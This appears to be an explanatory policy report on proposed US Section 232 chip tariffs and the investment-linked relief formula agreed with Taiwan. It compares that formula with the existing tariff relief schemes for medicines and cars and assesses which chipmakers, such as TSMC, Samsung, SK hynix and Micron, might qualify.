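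Importers would have to document all this. Deloitte Taiwan's tax specialists say in UDN's *232條款稅率25%、產銷雙向調整 勤業眾信：台商應重新評估影響* that, for goods containing chips, customs requires a bill of materials (the list of a product's parts) and the chips' share of the product's value or function. These requirements apply to phase one, which affects few products, yet the specialists still found the rules on paperwork and on tracking the use of imports unclear. Phase two could extend the same requirements to every laptop and game console.

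The value of an allowance also depends on whether it exempts a whole device or only the chips inside. Suppose a $1,000 laptop contains $200 worth of chips and faces a 15% tariff on its whole value, which comes to $150. If an allowance covers all of its chips, the importer might owe nothing, or might still owe $120 on the other $800. In the second case, even a chipmaker with a very large allowance could do little for customers who buy finished devices.

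### Passing the allowance to customers

Under the formula, the company that builds the fab gets the allowance, but another company often pays the tariff. For example, a contract manufacturer or a cloud company may import a server with Nvidia processors that TSMC made in Taiwan. TSMC imports nothing in that case, so if it could use its allowance only for its own imports, the allowance would do almost nothing to reduce tariffs on servers.

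In February 2026 the Financial Times reported a plan that would let TSMC pass tariff exemptions to its American customers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The size of the exemptions would depend on how much TSMC was building in the United States. Jacobs summarized the report for the technology site TechSpot in *Trump administration considers linking chip tariff exemptions to TSMC's US investment expansion*. The plan was still changing and needed Trump's approval. The Commerce Department, the White House and TSMC declined to comment, and no official has since publicly confirmed the plan.

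One of the newspaper's sources said the government had not decided how to distribute the exemptions or how to verify production forecasts. An administration official said the administration would watch the results "like hawks" because it did not want the plan to look like a "giveaway" to TSMC. It could look like one because TSMC would choose which companies to pass its exemptions on to, and the exemptions would be worth money to those companies.

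TSMC could divide the allowance among its customers in proportion to their orders, which would be simple and would favor the largest buyers. It could reserve the allowance for customers who agree to buy from its Arizona fabs, which would make demand for those fabs more certain. It could also charge for the allowance, openly or through higher chip prices. Customers would then still bear part of the cost of the tariff, but would pay it to TSMC instead of the US Treasury. A small American hardware company might get no share and pay the full duty on the same chips that a larger rival imports duty-free.

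The government could limit these effects by attaching the exemption to the chip. TSMC would issue a certificate with each exempt batch, and whoever imported the chips, loose or inside a server, would present it to customs. But every assembler would have to pass the certificates along with the chips, and TSMC would still choose which batches received them. Alternatively, Commerce could divide the allowance among importers, which would take the choice away from TSMC but require officials to decide how many duty-free chips each company should get.

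Jacobs describes the arrangement both as exemptions and as a pool of "rebates". An importer with an exemption pays no duty at the border, while one due a rebate pays the duty first and gets the money back later. A company importing billions of dollars' worth of servers would therefore need a lot of cash while it waited for a rebate.

### Which suppliers are covered

Taiwan wants its suppliers to benefit along with its chipmakers. In May, Cheng listed two separate benefits for investors, according to udn: the allowance, and an exemption for the materials, equipment and components they need. In November she added that Taiwanese suppliers could share in the exemption even if they had not invested in the United States, udn reported. Presumably the exemption would cover only goods bound for an investor's American plant.

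Other accounts merge the two benefits. In January, BowerGroupAsia described the 2.5 multiple as a quota for raw materials and equipment. According to UDN, Kung told Taiwan's parliament on 4 December that officials were still discussing with the Commerce Department how much of the supply chain could go on the "2.5 times" exemption list. He gave machine tools and materials as examples, and said the government would fight for as much as it could get. A limit counted in wafers makes little sense for a machine tool, so a separate exemption seems more workable. If suppliers' goods counted against the allowance, each machine a chipmaker imported would leave room for fewer chips. The American fact sheet does not mention an exemption for materials and equipment.

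Taiwan has been trying to settle these points before the tariff arrives. In May, Cheng asked Washington to confirm the preferential treatment first and said her government would help companies negotiate their individual allowances and the list of covered goods, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026). She said "hopefully not too soon" when asked when she expected the tariff. In June she said that until the terms were confirmed, "the later the better", as udn reported. Her government was still negotiating the list in late November.

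If the tariff took effect before the two governments finished their talks, importers might have to pay it in the meantime. The US government could refund them later. It published its May notice on car parts and wood four weeks after the lower rates took effect, and the notice provided for refunds of duty already collected. But until a refund was confirmed, a company would have to price its chips without knowing whether it would get the money back.

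### The tariff beyond the allowance

Taiwanese officials say that imports above the allowance would face a tariff of at most 15%, and that this figure is in the memorandum. The American fact sheet mentions only a "lower preferential" rate for these imports, although it gives an explicit 15% ceiling for Taiwanese car parts and wood. The day after the signing, Cheng said that the final rates and quotas for chips were not yet settled, according to Focus Taiwan, and BowerGroupAsia wrote that Taiwan was still pushing for the 15%. By May, Cheng was listing the 15% ceiling among the agreed terms. It may be in the memorandum, but the United States has not stated it publicly.

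The 15% would apply "without stacking", meaning it includes the ordinary customs duty. Under the May notice, for example, if the ordinary duty on a car part is 2.5%, the Section 232 tariff adds 12.5%, for a total of 15%. If the ordinary duty is already 15% or more, the Section 232 tariff adds nothing. According to Deloitte's specialists, most products in the chip investigation had no ordinary duty before, so the rule would change little for them.

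Taiwan has been promised any lower general US tariff rate. National Development Council Minister Yeh Chun-hsien told parliament on 4 December that the promise also covers any better rate another country negotiates.

The US has also made tariff promises to other chip producers. Deloitte's specialists wrote in January that the American trade deals with the European Union, Japan and South Korea all set the Section 232 tariff on chips at 15%. That is accurate for the EU, whose August 2025 joint statement with the US capped the combined ordinary and Section 232 duties on European semiconductors at 15%. Japan's promise is less direct. Its government described the July 2025 deal as an assurance that the US would treat Japan no worse than other countries on chips, which leads to 15% only because the EU has that cap.

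South Korea has no fixed number either. In a joint document of November 2025, Washington promised it terms no worse than those for any country with an equal or larger volume of chip trade, according to KBS World's *EEUU fija primero con Taiwán las exenciones en semiconductores*. KBS took this to mean Taiwan, but said it was unclear how the promise would work in practice. South Korea could argue that the promise entitles Samsung and SK hynix to the 2.5 and 1.5 multiples as well as to the 15%. But Cheng said in January that American negotiators had told Taiwan its allowance was better than other countries' arrangements. Washington would find it hard to stand by both statements if South Korea asked for the same multiples.

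| Exporter | Promised terms for a broad chip tariff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese company building in the US | No tariff within the allowance; at most 15% beyond it | Both governments on the allowance; only Taiwan on the 15% |
| Taiwanese company not building in the US | No clear ceiling | Lutnick spoke of 100% |
| European Union | At most 15%, including ordinary duty | Joint statement, August 2025 |
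| Japan | No worse than other countries | Japanese government; Deloitte gives 15% |
| South Korea | No worse than countries with as much chip trade | KBS World; Deloitte gives 15% |

These promises weaken the threat behind the policy. Lutnick said in January that Taiwanese companies that did not build in the United States would probably face a 100% tariff. A European chipmaker that built nothing there would pay at most 15%, if Washington kept its promise. In January and May, Cheng presented Taiwan's 15% ceiling as a benefit for companies that invest, although in November she described it more loosely as something Taiwan had secured. If only investors qualify, a Taiwanese company with no American plant could pay several times as much as a European competitor that also had none.

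A company could also lower its tariff rate very cheaply, because the published terms set no minimum size for the American plant. A small plant would earn a small allowance, but it might also cut the tariff on all the company's remaining imports from 100% to 15%. For a company with large imports and little interest in moving production, that cut would be worth far more than the allowance.

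## What do the relief schemes for medicines and cars show?

The administration already runs two schemes that lower Section 232 tariffs for companies that produce in the United States. A drug company gets a lower rate if the Commerce Department approves its plan to move production to the country, and a carmaker gets a credit for the cars it assembles there. Both schemes are law, and Lutnick named the one for medicines as his model for chips.

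### The tariff on patented medicines

Trump imposed the medicine tariff by proclamation on 2 April 2026. Foreign plants make about 53% of the patented medicines distributed in the United States, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Pharmaceuticals and Pharmaceutical Ingredients Into the United States* (2026), and domestic plants make only 15%, by volume, of the active ingredients for patented medicines sold there.

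The default rate of 100% applies to a drug only if it has a valid US patent and appears in one of two Food and Drug Administration registers (Mondaq, *Trade Winds Shift For Pharma*, 2026). The ingredients of these drugs face the same rate. Generic drugs are exempt for now.

A company with an approved onshoring plan pays a 20% tariff until 2 April 2030, when its rate returns to 100%. If it also signs a most-favored-nation (MFN) pricing agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services, it pays no tariff until 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends. Trade deals cap the tariff at 15% on medicines made in the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Liechtenstein. Importers now pay no Section 232 duty on British medicines, according to WilmerHale's *Section 232 Pharmaceutical Tariffs Are Now In Effect* (2026). If more than one rate applies to a product, the importer pays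 the lowest.

The table shows the duty on $100 million worth of patented medicines, assuming no ordinary customs duty.

| Company's position | Made in a country with no ceiling | Made in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | $100 million | $15 million |
| Approved onshoring plan | $20 million | $15 million |
| Onshoring plan and pricing agreement | Nothing | Nothing |

An onshoring plan alone does not help a company that makes its medicines in Ireland, because the plan's 20% rate is higher than the 15% the company already pays. A chip scheme could have the same problem, because the EU also has a 15% ceiling for chips. A 20% rate for investors would not help a company that makes its chips in the EU, so Commerce would have to offer it less than 15% or a duty-free allowance like Taiwan's.

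The table also shows that "if you build here, you don't pay" is true only for drug companies that accept the pricing terms. A company that builds in the United States but refuses those terms can still owe 20% on its imports. No equivalent price promise has been reported for chips, so the medicine rules do not show whether a chipmaker's investment would earn it a zero rate or just a lower one.

Some medicines are exempt regardless of what their maker has agreed to. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance and Procedures for Implementing Tariff Adjustments for Specialty Pharmaceuticals* (2026) defined nine categories, including gene therapies and drugs used only for rare diseases. Drugs in these categories are exempt from the tariff if they come from a country with a trade deal or meet an urgent American health need. The Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, decides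 which needs are urgent.

### How a company gets its plan approved

The commerce secretary approves, monitors and enforces the onshoring plans. His department published the application rules on 13 May in the Federal Register's *Procedures To Apply for Company-Specific Onshoring Agreements To Obtain Tariff Adjustments* (2026). The rules set no minimum for how much a company must invest or what share of production it must move. Commerce decides each case individually, with no deadline.

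An applicant has to list its new American investment between 20 January 2025 and 20 January 2029. The period starts on the day Trump took office, more than a year before he imposed the tariff, so projects already under way can count. The applicant also has to specify which patented products it will move to the US, and what share of its US sales will come from domestic production by the end of the period.

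The company doesn't have to move all its production to the United States. For products it wants to keep making abroad, it must explain why moving them is commercially unfeasible and estimate what American factories for them would cost. It then states how much it will spend on other new facilities in the United States, excluding research and operating costs. In effect, a company can make up for leaving some production abroad by building other facilities in the United States, but Commerce has not said how much building would be enough.

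A senior officer certifies the application under penalty of perjury. The company sets milestones, such as the start and completion dates of each construction project, and promises to report on them at least twice a year with audited figures. Commerce estimated that 450 companies would apply and that each would need eight hours to apply. Eight hours seems optimistic, because applicants must give the cost of hypothetical factories.

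The proclamation lets companies get the 20% or zero rate before the Commerce Department has approved them, if the secretary thinks they are likely to qualify soon, for example because they have an agreement in principle. This spares them the 100% rate while officials review their applications, but it also gives the secretary wide discretion over who pays it.

Commerce limits who can use the relief and for which drugs. The drug company names its importers, Commerce approves them, and customs officers receive a list of their registration numbers along with the products and foreign factories covered. Unless Commerce agrees otherwise, the lower rate excludes drugs that the company bought or licensed after 2 April 2026 and drugs that it did not mainly develop itself, so a company with a zero rate can't buy a rival's imported drug and bring it in duty-free.

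This last rule would need changes to work for chips. Under the same wording, TSMC would get no relief for the Nvidia processors it makes, because Nvidia developed them. Nvidia might get relief instead, since the medicine rules let a company count production it moves to an American contract manufacturer.

If a company fails to meet its commitments, the secretary may raise its tariff rate. He may also charge the tariff on past imports if the government concludes that the company committed fraud or deliberately misled officials. The proclamation mentions back duties only in those cases, so a company that made an honest attempt and failed would probably keep what it had saved. A chipmaker that canceled a fab in a slump could argue that it should keep its savings too.

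The end dates themselves provide some enforcement. For a company with both agreements, the tariff on imports from countries without a ceiling rises from zero to 20% in January 2029 and to 100% in April 2030. The increases matter little if the company has moved production to the US by then, because the tariff does not apply to medicines of US origin. But both dates fall after Trump leaves office, and a company may expect his successor to change the rates.

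### What happened when the duties began

The annexes to Trump's proclamation set different terms for different companies. Annex II lists the agreements Lutnick had already signed with individual companies, whose imports are exempt under the terms of those agreements. The tariff took effect on 31 July for the 17 large drugmakers named in Annex III and on 29 September for all other companies.

The tariff probably brought in little revenue from the July date. The 17 companies in Annex III were those that the administration had sent letters in July 2025 demanding lower prices, and all of them had signed pricing agreements by late April 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *MFN Goes Mid-Market* (2026). Fierce Biotech's *Trump slaps 100% duties on imported drugs but leaves plenty of exceptions* reported that 16 had signed by the time Trump announced the tariff; Regeneron was the last to sign.

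Nine mid-sized companies, including Teva, Astellas and UCB, followed with pricing agreements on 31 August, four weeks before the tariff would have reached them. Together they pledged to invest at least $19.6 billion in the US. That brought the total to 26 companies, which the White House says cover 89% of the market for branded drugs. Bayer was still negotiating in November, according to BioSpace's *With MFN now embedded in pharma, execs see little impact*.

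Commerce does not appear to have published figures on how much trade faces the full 100% tariff, but the share is probably small. If all 26 companies also have the onshoring plans that the zero rate requires, the full tariff can apply only to the remaining 11% of the branded market. If that part of the market resembles the whole, a little over half of its products are imported, which is about 6% of the branded market. Some of those imports come from Europe and face a 15% tariff, and others are exempt specialty drugs. Ireland exported $102.1 billion worth of medicines to the United States in 2025, and The Irish Times' *Ireland and its pharma sector remains in Donald Trump’s spotlight* (2026) reported on 26 November that these exports still faced no tariff.

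The companies that still face the duties are mostly small. Marta Wosińska of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that more than 100 firms still had products subject to the duties when the second phase began. Some own no factories and pay contract manufacturers in countries such as India and Singapore. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Tariffs cast cloud over smaller biotechs*, reported that such firms might hire an American contract manufacturer, merge with a larger company or sell the drug. A trade group for mid-sized biotechnology companies had already complained in April of an "unfair two-tiered system". Small chip designers could face a similar problem if relief went only to companies that can afford to build factories.

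It is hard to tell how strictly Commerce has judged the plans. Neither WilmerHale nor Gibson Dunn mentions a plan that Commerce refused or revoked. But the department promises to keep applications confidential, so a refusal could easily stay private. The secretary must publish a notice when he raises a company's rate for breaking its commitments, though it is still early for such penalties. A company whose plan Commerce approved in the summer might not owe its first audited report until the winter.

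The pricing agreements are secret as well. The White House fact sheet on the August deals does not list what the nine companies received, though some of them have announced it themselves. Sun Pharma said its agreement delays the tariff for more than two years, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Trump strikes drug pricing, tariff deals with nine mid-sized biopharma companies*. UA.News' *US Democrats demand disclosure of drug pricing deals* reported that senior Democrats in Congress have asked the companies for the full terms. The Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas once their party takes control in January.

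The administration got most of the large drugmakers to sign, which helps explain why Lutnick would want to repeat the approach. But it offered them more than tariff relief. Companies that give Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, lower prices through a voluntary program also avoid a mandatory pricing scheme in Medicare, the program for older people. Only four companies ended up subject to that scheme, according to Swissinfo's *Pharma pushes for higher European drug prices, Trump or no Trump*. Signing may also have cost the drugmakers little. Gibson Dunn notes that Medicaid brings in a small share of revenue for many specialty drugs, while a 100% tariff could threaten a mid-sized company's survival. A chipmaker would have to commit to a fab costing many billions of dollars, so the drug companies' willingness to sign is weak evidence that chipmakers would do the same.

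The investment totals should be read with similar caution. Large drugmakers had pledged hundreds of billions of dollars by April 2026, before any of them owed the tariff. The threat of the tariff may have prompted some of those pledges, but the totals do not separate new projects from ones the companies would have built anyway.

### The carmakers' credit

The scheme for cars bases relief on production rather than plans. Since spring 2025, importers have paid a 25% Section 232 tariff on cars and many car parts, according to GHY's *U.S. Applies a 25% Tariff on Imports of Autos and Parts* (2025). The parts tariff also raised costs for carmakers with American factories, which use many imported parts, so Trump gave them a credit, officially an "import adjustment offset", that they can use to pay the duty on parts.

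The credit is a percentage of the total suggested retail price of the cars that a company assembles in the United States. It started at 3.75%, as the proclamation text on govinfo (2025) shows. The figure comes from multiplying the tariff rate by the share of a car's value that Trump wanted to shield:

25% tariff × 15% of the car's value = 3.75%

Trump originally planned to cut the credit to 2.5% after a year, which would have covered the tariff on 10% of a car's value, and to end it in 2027. In October 2025 he extended it to 2030, as AP's *Trump offers US automakers additional relief from his tariffs* (2025) reported, and kept it at 3.75%. It now covers cars assembled between 3 April 2025 and 30 April 2030, according to a Commerce document on OMB.report. Companies can keep using leftover credit after that date until it runs out.

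Suppose a carmaker assembles 500,000 cars a year in the United States, and their average retail price is $40,000. The cars are worth $20 billion, so the company earns a credit of $750 million. If it imports $4 billion worth of parts, it owes $1 billion in duty and pays $250 million after the credit. At the 2.5% rate that Trump dropped, the credit would have been $500 million and the company would have paid twice as much.

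The company earns another $1,500 in credit for each additional car it assembles, so Commerce doesn't have to check on a promised factory. Plants that opened decades ago also qualify, so a company can collect the credit without investing anything new. Because the credit depends on where the company assembles the car, it earns as much for a car full of imported parts as for one of the same price made mostly from American parts.

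The credit applies only to duties on parts. A carmaker that assembles one model in the United States still pays the full tariff on other models it imports. A chip scheme modeled closely on this credit would exempt the materials and equipment a fab needs, but not the company's imported chips. Taiwan's formula helps the company much more because it exempts imported chips, the same kind of product that the American factory makes.

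### The three designs compared

The table sets the two existing schemes beside the chip terms agreed with Taiwan.

| | Medicines | Cars | Chips, under the Taiwan terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Agreed with Taiwan, not yet US law |
| What a company must do | Get an onshoring plan approved; also sign a pricing agreement to pay nothing | Assemble cars in the United States | Build new chip capacity in the United States |
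| When relief starts | On approval, or earlier if Commerce expects to approve the plan | When the company assembles cars | During the approved construction period |
| What the company gets | A 20% or zero rate, with no published limit on quantity | A credit of 3.75% of the cars' retail value, for duty on parts | A duty-free allowance of 2.5 times planned capacity, later 1.5 times finished capacity, and a lower rate beyond it |
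| If it fails to deliver | Commerce may raise its rate, and may charge back duties for fraud | It earns less credit | No published rule |
| When relief ends | 20 January 2029 for the zero rate; 2 April 2030 for the 20% rate | 30 April 2030 for new credit | No published date |

The schemes also differ in how much relief they give. With a 25% tariff, the 3.75% credit for carmakers cancels the duty on imports worth 15% of what a company makes in the United States. If the governments measure capacity in dollars, Taiwan's multiple for a finished fab cancels the duty on imports worth 150% of American output, ten times as much. The one-to-one rule that the administration considered in 2025 would cover imports worth 100%.

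The timing of tariff relief determines how much the government could lose on a factory that never opens. A hypothetical chipmaker imports $10 billion worth of chips a year and faces a 25% tariff, or $2.5 billion a year. It plans an American factory that would take four years to build and produce $2 billion worth of chips a year.

If Commerce cut its rate by four-fifths, as it does for a drug company with an onshoring plan, the chipmaker would pay 5%, or $500 million a year, and save $8 billion over the four years of construction. Under the Taiwan terms, $5 billion of its yearly imports would enter duty-free and the rest would be taxed at 15%, the ceiling that Taiwan reports, so it would pay $750 million a year and save $7 billion over the same period. With a credit for output, it would save nothing until the fab opened.

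If the company then abandoned the fab, the government would have given up $7 billion or $8 billion under the first two designs, less whatever the company had spent on construction that the country could still use. Under the third design, the credit for output, the government would have lost nothing. But the company would have received no help while it was paying for the fab, while competitors with older American fabs would have collected relief from the first day.

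## Which companies would probably qualify?

The US government has not published a list of companies that would get relief from a broad chip tariff, or criteria for choosing them. The only evidence is the formula agreed with Taiwan, the tariff rules for medicines and cars, and a few remarks by Trump and Lutnick. Based on that evidence, TSMC would almost certainly qualify and Chinese chipmakers almost certainly would not. For most other companies, the answer depends on questions the Commerce Department has not answered, such as whether packaging counts as production.

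### TSMC and Samsung

TSMC would probably qualify. It already makes chips in Arizona, and the US negotiated its only published exemption formula with Taiwan, where TSMC is based. The company announced a $12 billion site in Phoenix in 2020. TSMC says it now plans to invest $265 billion there, up from the $165 billion it planned until July.

Most of that money has yet to become working factories. The first fab has been in volume production since late 2024, and TSMC has finished building the second, according to Plant Services' *TSMC to invest $100 billion to expand semiconductor manufacturing facilities in Arizona*. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reported that mass production in the second fab should start in the third quarter of 2027. The second fab's allowance therefore depends on how completion is defined. If completion means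 a finished building, the allowance may already be limited to the lower multiple of 1.5, but if it means mass production, TSMC could claim 2.5 times the fab's capacity until late 2027.

The number of later fabs that would count is also uncertain. TSMC describes six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center as "underway", but has announced only an "intent" to build the July expansion. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) puts the total at ten fabs, including those from July. If all the fabs were the same size and earned the same multiple, counting ten instead of six would raise TSMC's allowance by two-thirds.

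TSMC is also considering a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, Texas, and has told officials there that a property tax break would be a deciding factor. Commerce presumably would not grant an allowance for a fab that TSMC has not yet decided to build, but it would need a rule for when a plan is firm enough to count. Otherwise, TSMC could earn relief by announcing more fabs.

Once the newly announced fabs are finished, Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips, those of the 2-nanometer generation and newer, according to Plant Services. (The industry names each generation by a length in nanometers, and smaller is newer.) At a multiple of 1.5, TSMC could import chips equal to another 45% of that capacity, so it could supply American buyers with 75% of its advanced chips without anyone owing the Section 232 duty on them. That would probably be enough, because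 many of the phones and computers that contain TSMC's chips are sold in other countries.

However, Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung secures key operation approval for $37B Taylor factory* that Taiwan restricts production of the newest chips, the 2-nanometer generation, to the island until at least 2028. Arizona would start making these chips roughly four years after Taiwan did. If Washington set a separate import allowance for each generation of chips, TSMC's finished Arizona fabs would not add to its allowance for the newest ones, so it would have to rely on the fabs it was still building.

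Samsung is also a strong candidate, but its relief might not cover the chips it most needs to import. It runs a fab in Austin, Texas, and is finishing a larger one in nearby Taylor, at a plant valued at $37 billion in Lee's article. According to reports in February, the Taylor fab would increase to full production in the second half of 2026, but that schedule has slipped. Trial runs are now expected in mid-to-late December and commercial production in 2027, according to Wang's *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (2026). Samsung said in July that it would start building a second Taylor fab by the end of 2026 and begin production there in 2030, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung to begin construction of 2nd chip fab in Texas* (2026).

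If South Korea got the same multiples as Taiwan, the second fab could be worth more to Samsung than the first, at least until 2030. Samsung could claim 2.5 times the second fab's planned capacity during construction. For the first, it could soon claim only 1.5 times capacity, and Commerce might decide the fab isn't new because Samsung began building it years before the tariff.

The Taylor plant makes processors and other logic chips that Samsung's customers design. Tesla, for example, signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for chips from the plant. But Samsung is the world's largest maker of memory chips, and it has no memory fab in the United States. If the government counted wafers regardless of chip type, each wafer of Tesla processors from Taylor would let Samsung import one or more wafers of Korean memory duty-free. If it set a separate allowance for each type of chip, Taylor's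 output would not exempt any of Samsung's memory imports.

Lutnick seems to want memory fabs in particular. On 9 July, he spoke at the site in Clay, New York, where the American memory maker Micron is building a fab. *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that he publicly urged Samsung and SK hynix to build in the United States too and said he was in talks with both. Neither Samsung's Texas project nor SK hynix's Indiana project includes a fab for DRAM, a computer's working memory, or for NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off.

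### SK hynix's packaging plant

SK hynix is the most doubtful case among the big chipmakers. It broke ground in August on a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, that will package high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM chips that supply data to AI processors. SK hynix will make the wafers in South Korea, package and test them in Indiana, and sell the finished memory to American customers as "Made in USA" products, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SK hynix promises groundbreaking future for US Korea AI*.

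The US government has already treated the plant as an investment in American chipmaking under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. In December 2024, the Biden administration awarded the project $458 million in grants and up to $500 million in loans, CNA's *SK Hynix holds groundbreaking ceremony* reported. Bill Frauenhofer, who runs the semiconductor investment office in Trump's Commerce Department, said the project would strengthen American packaging, according to The Tribune's *SK hynix launches USD 3.87 billion US HBM packaging project in Indiana*.

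However, the Indiana plant would still depend on Korean wafers, so it would do less than a fab to reduce the reliance on foreign chips that Trump cited as a security threat. Lutnick had also known about the project for more than a year when he urged SK hynix to build in the United States, which suggests that he did not think the plant was enough.

The Taiwan formula could also give a packaging plant as large an allowance as a much more expensive fab. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said the company's Indiana plant would have a capacity of "several hundred thousand wafers" a year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to start HBM4E production in Indiana in 2029*. If that means 300,000, and the government counts a packaged wafer the same as a wafer made in a fab, SK hynix could import 750,000 wafers' worth of memory a year duty-free while it builds the plant. A fab making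 25,000 wafers a month would earn the same allowance, but an advanced fab of that size can cost several times the $4 billion that SK hynix is spending. Commerce could avoid this by counting each packaged wafer as a fraction of a fab-made one, or by counting only the value that the plant adds to each wafer.

After completion, the allowance would fall to 450,000 wafers a year. But the Korean wafers supplied to the plant might count as imports. If so, they would use up 300,000 of the allowance and leave 150,000 for everything else SK hynix sells in the United States.

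If packaging earned no allowance, SK hynix might owe duty on the wafers it sent to Indiana. The duty would still be lower than on finished HBM from South Korea, because an unpackaged wafer is worth less. Some of the Indiana HBM might also leave the country, because HBM has to be mounted next to an AI processor before use, and most of that work takes place in Taiwan. When the combined unit returned to the United States, the importer could owe duty on the memory as well as the processor.

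SK hynix also expects to start mass production at the plant only in the third quarter of 2029, more than five months after Trump leaves office. If relief depended on output, as it does for carmakers, SK hynix would get no relief for the plant during Trump's term.

SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm has dropped plans for two memory fabs in New York, which would have fit the Taiwan formula far better than a packaging plant. SK hynix wanted to help pay for them with revenue from an expanded NAND factory in Dalian, China. The expansion required US export licenses for chipmaking equipment, which Washington has not granted, Lee reported on 6 December. The case suggests that US limits on chipmaking in China can hinder the administration's effort to bring fabs to the United States.

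SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK hynix, expects its American investments and assets to exceed $45 billion by 2030, according to The Tribune. Much of that is in energy and other technologies. The formula agreed with Taiwan counts only chip capacity, but SK hynix would look like a large investor if the government counted all of its group's American spending.

### The dispute with South Korea

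Korean memory makers say that American fabs would raise their costs. TSMC benefits from being close to American chip designers, but DRAM and NAND makers compete mainly on the cost of a fairly standard product. They keep that cost down by grouping very large fabs together to share suppliers, power, water and experienced engineers. A single fab in the United States would lose much of this advantage, and a full cluster would require enormous spending on infrastructure, Korea JoongAng Daily reported in October. American companies could pay more for servers as a result.

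Samsung and SK hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won, about $299 billion, toward a planned cluster of four fabs in southwestern South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*. Each pledge is roughly 75 times the budget for the Indiana plant.

Micron's plans weaken the objection somewhat. It said in July that it would invest about $250 billion in the United States through 2035, so at least one memory maker thinks it can run a large cluster there. But Micron is expanding in its home country, near its own suppliers and engineers, while Samsung and SK hynix would have to build a second cluster while still paying for the one at home. They also don't seem to be in a hurry. The Korea Times' *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure* (2026) quoted industry officials who said that American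 investment would depend on the market and that customers would end up bearing the cost of any tariff. The threat to pass on that cost is believable because memory is in short supply.

In October, as Korean government sources described growing US pressure for chip investment, Korea JoongAng Daily reported a view that the United States wants to divert investment away from South Korea and limit further Korean investment in China. The newspaper gave no official source for this view, but noted that the pressure had grown around the time Seoul began moving ahead with the southwestern cluster. People see US pressure on Taiwan, by comparison, partly as insurance against a Chinese invasion.

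USTR criticized that cluster on 25 November in its findings on excess factory capacity. It argued that tax breaks, infrastructure and other state support had led Korean companies to build more than the market would justify. It also warned that a natural disaster could interrupt the world's memory supply because so much of it is made in South Korea, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion*. Two Korean companies hold more than 70% of the DRAM market and 51% of NAND sales, by USTR's figures.

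The US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed a tariff that would bring the total on Korean goods to 15%. Most of those goods already face a 12.5% forced-labor tariff, so the new duty would add at most 2.5 percentage points, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). However, USTR could raise the tariff to as much as 25% if it finds the talks and South Korea's existing commitments unsatisfactory. The maximum for Japan and the European Union is 20%, and USTR did not explain the difference.

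This threat is separate from the broad chip tariff. USTR's proposal exempts Korean chips, so a 25% tariff would fall on other Korean exporters because of a policy that favors chipmakers. It would affect Samsung and SK hynix mostly through the Korean government, which might then press them to build in the United States.

South Korea's industry ministry disputed the finding, saying that companies and market demand drive investment in the country, not the state, according to The Korea Times' *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now* reported that the government has no plans to abandon the four new fabs and expects the 15% ceiling in its trade deal to hold. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan called keeping the ceiling "a solid result in itself". He may have feared a worse outcome because South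 Korea's trade surplus with the United States reached $102.3 billion in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

Three days later, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, defended the cluster by arguing that the government now has "a bigger role to play than individual firms do". His statement makes the ministry's argument harder to defend, and USTR could quote it to support its own case.

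Korean industry officials also argue that it makes little sense to accuse South Korea of making too much memory while the world is short of it. USTR answers that a glut could arrive when the new fabs open. Fabs take years to build, so today's shortage does not disprove that. But Micron's expansion will add to supply in the same years, and nobody in the administration has called it excessive.

South Korea has also promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, capped at $20 billion a year, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't, industry to discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity* (2026). That pledge may do little for its chipmakers, because it also covers projects that add no chip capacity, such as a $22.3 billion gas-fired power plant in Texas that Seoul announced in October. Unless Washington agrees to credit such projects toward tariff relief, Samsung and SK hynix would have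 to earn that relief with their own US factories.

### American chipmakers with factories abroad

American chipmakers import chips too, and a tariff applies to their imports just as it does to Samsung's. Micron has large fabs in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore. Intel makes chips in Ireland and Israel. Texas Instruments makes them in Germany, Japan and China, and GlobalFoundries in Germany and Singapore.

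Most descriptions of the exemption concern foreign companies. The CNBC question that Lutnick answered with "exactly right" was about foreign companies' investment, and the Taiwan formula is for Taiwanese companies. But the January proclamation describes an offset for companies that invest in American chip production, without mentioning nationality. The medicine and car schemes also cover American companies, such as Regeneron, one of the 17 drugmakers named in the medicine proclamation.

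Trump will most likely give American chipmakers relief on at least the same terms as foreign ones. If he left them out, Micron would owe the full tariff on memory from its fabs in Asia, despite its plan to invest $250 billion in the US, while a foreign rival with a much smaller American project could import duty-free. The US government also bought about a tenth of Intel in August 2025 and would lose money if the tariff hurt the company.

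How much tariff relief companies get depends on whether existing factories count. The Taiwan formula grants an allowance only for new capacity, so Intel and Texas Instruments would get nothing for the American fabs they have run for decades. Under a scheme like the carmakers' credit, they would get relief for those fabs from the first day.

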